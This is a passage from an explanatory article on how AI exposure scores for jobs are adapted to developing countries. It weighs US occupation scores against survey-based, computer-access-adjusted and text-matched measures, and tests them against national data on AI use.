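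US scores can still give a rough idea of which countries are more exposed. Garg and colleagues built country-specific scores by asking a language model about automation in each country. They also weighted Felten's US scores by local employment, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two measures across 91 countries. Much of that agreement is presumably because rich countries have more professionals, which both measures take into account.

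### Will low computer use last?

One could reasonably object that the country-specific scores treat a temporary condition as a feature of the job. If an accountant in Accra has a low score because the office has few computers, the score will be out of date once the office gets more. The STEP interviews used in the study took place between 2012 and 2014, so some offices have surely changed since then.

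The study itself provides evidence for this objection. Among 13 high-income countries with detailed data from both PIAAC cycles, average exposure rose in all but Hungary between the 2010s and the early 2020s. Growing computer use contributed most to the rise, and changes in the mix of occupations contributed little. Exposure also tended to rise more where it had been lower, although 13 countries are too few to be sure of this pattern. Since work changed this much in rich countries in about a decade, it can change in Ghana too.

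Computers are also the factor most closely linked to differences between countries. In the main estimate, computer use accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in exposure, compared with 19 per cent for the mix of occupations and 17 per cent for education, literacy and other personal characteristics. The share for computer use falls to 24 per cent when Lewandowski and colleagues control for a national index of health and schooling instead of GDP per capita, so it is hard to tell how much of the link is due to computers.

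Part of the link between computer use and exposure is also built into the measure. The email question helps predict 31 of the 35 abilities, so people who don't use a computer get lower scores on almost all of them. This doesn't make the country-specific scores wrong, since someone who works without a computer can hand less of the job to an AI system today, but it does make them sensitive to how people get online.

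US scores can't tell us what will happen once everyone has a computer. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate that raising computer use from the Chinese to the American level is associated with an increase in exposure of only 0.10, about 15 per cent of the gap between the two countries. The rest of the gap reflects other differences, such as education and the mix of jobs. An accountant who gets a laptop, for example, may still spend most of the day on invoices if that is all clients want.

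A US score is best read as the exposure an occupation would have if the work came to resemble American work. It could be useful for thinking about the next twenty years, but it describes the next two years poorly. A survey score describes the work people did at the time of the survey, and it will probably become too low as offices go digital.

Phones complicate both interpretations, because people can use AI without an office computer. Schaal describes a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got business advice over WhatsApp from a GPT-4 assistant. Revenue and profits rose by 0.20 standard deviations for those who were already doing well and fell by 0.11 for those doing badly. Many of these entrepreneurs would presumably have had low exposure on a measure that relies on email and spreadsheets, yet AI advice affected their businesses.

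### Adjusting for access to a computer

Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta dealt with access more directly in their study of 22 Latin American and Caribbean countries. They kept the ILO's earlier exposure scores, which GPT-4 had produced from ISCO task descriptions, and estimated who could use the technology. Most of the region's household surveys do not record whether people use a computer at work, but PIAAC does. They therefore used PIAAC to estimate how computer use varies with occupation and with worker and country characteristics, then predicted it for people in the household surveys.

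They divided exposed jobs into those that AI might automate, those in which it might make workers more productive, and a large group that could fall into either category. Between 2 and 5 per cent of jobs were in the first group and between 8 and 12 per cent in the second. Nearly half of the jobs in the second group were held by people who did not use a computer at work. The ILO's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America* puts the number of these jobs held by people without computers at work at about 17 million. The share was higher in the region's poorer countries.

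This adjustment is simple enough to use wherever a household survey exists, but it corrects for only one of the differences between countries. A Honduran accountant with a computer gets the occupation's full score, even if the job differs from the standard description in other ways. The adjustment also cannot show that a worker without a computer does different tasks. Combining it with the scores of Lewandowski and colleagues would count much of the effect of computer access twice, because their questions on email and spreadsheets already include it.

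### Matching tasks by their wording

Carbonero, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, transferred American scores to Laos and Vietnam without using occupation codes. They started with existing measures of how AI affects O\*NET work activities in the United States. They then compared the wording of these activities with that of the skills in the STEP survey, using SBERT, a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings.

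If an American activity such as "prepare written reports" is close in meaning to a STEP question about writing at work, the question gets much of that activity's AI score. Workers in Laos and Vietnam then get scores based on which of the surveyed tasks they say they do. Two people with the same occupation code can therefore have different scores, and the scores avoid the errors that occur when a crosswalk puts a market trader in the wrong category.

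Carbonero and colleagues found that workers in Laos are less likely than those in Vietnam to be in the "machine terrain", where AI will change occupations and may displace some workers. The direction of this difference is plausible, since Vietnam is richer. But the STEP data for the two countries are hard to compare, as their very different answers about presentations showed. The idea behind the method is probably more valuable than this first result.

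It still relies on US judgements of what AI can do with each activity. That seems a smaller assumption than treating occupations as identical across countries, because writing a report varies less between countries than being a manager does. The assumption can still fail if the reports are in Lao, because AI systems have far less text to learn from in Lao than in English.

### Where do people use AI?

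Researchers can test exposure scores against data on actual use, and by 2026 several AI companies had published such data by country. Murugan and colleagues compared their national exposure scores with the use of Anthropic's Claude in one week of February 2026, with OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use in 2025, and with Microsoft's estimates of how many working-age people used any of a range of AI tools in early 2026.

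People in countries with higher exposure use AI much more. Exposure accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in Claude use, 81 per cent in ChatGPT use and 61 per cent in Microsoft's measure of AI use. When a country's exposure score is 0.10 higher, Claude use per working-age person is about 12 times as high, and the share of people using any AI tool is about 20 percentage points higher.

The first of these estimates implies that Claude use per person would be well over 200 times as high in Luxembourg as in Burundi, although exposure is only 2.6 times as high. Murugan and colleagues' scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Exposure scores that are the same everywhere thus greatly understate how unequally people use AI. Differences in tasks could explain part of the gap in use, but so could subscription prices, language and internet access.

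The close fit is weak evidence that the occupation scores are right. Murugan and colleagues found that the share of white-collar workers alone explains 91 per cent of the variation in their exposure measure. Once they included that share and national income, adding exposure did almost nothing to improve the predictions of AI use. Almost any measure that is higher in countries with more white-collar workers and higher incomes would have fitted closely too.

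Researchers also cannot use national totals to tell whether US scores or country-specific ones are more accurate, because both predict less AI use in poorer countries. They would have to compare people in the same occupation across countries. If Ghanaian accountants with a computer and a reliable connection used AI as much as American accountants do, and for the same tasks, the US scores would look more accurate than the surveys suggest.
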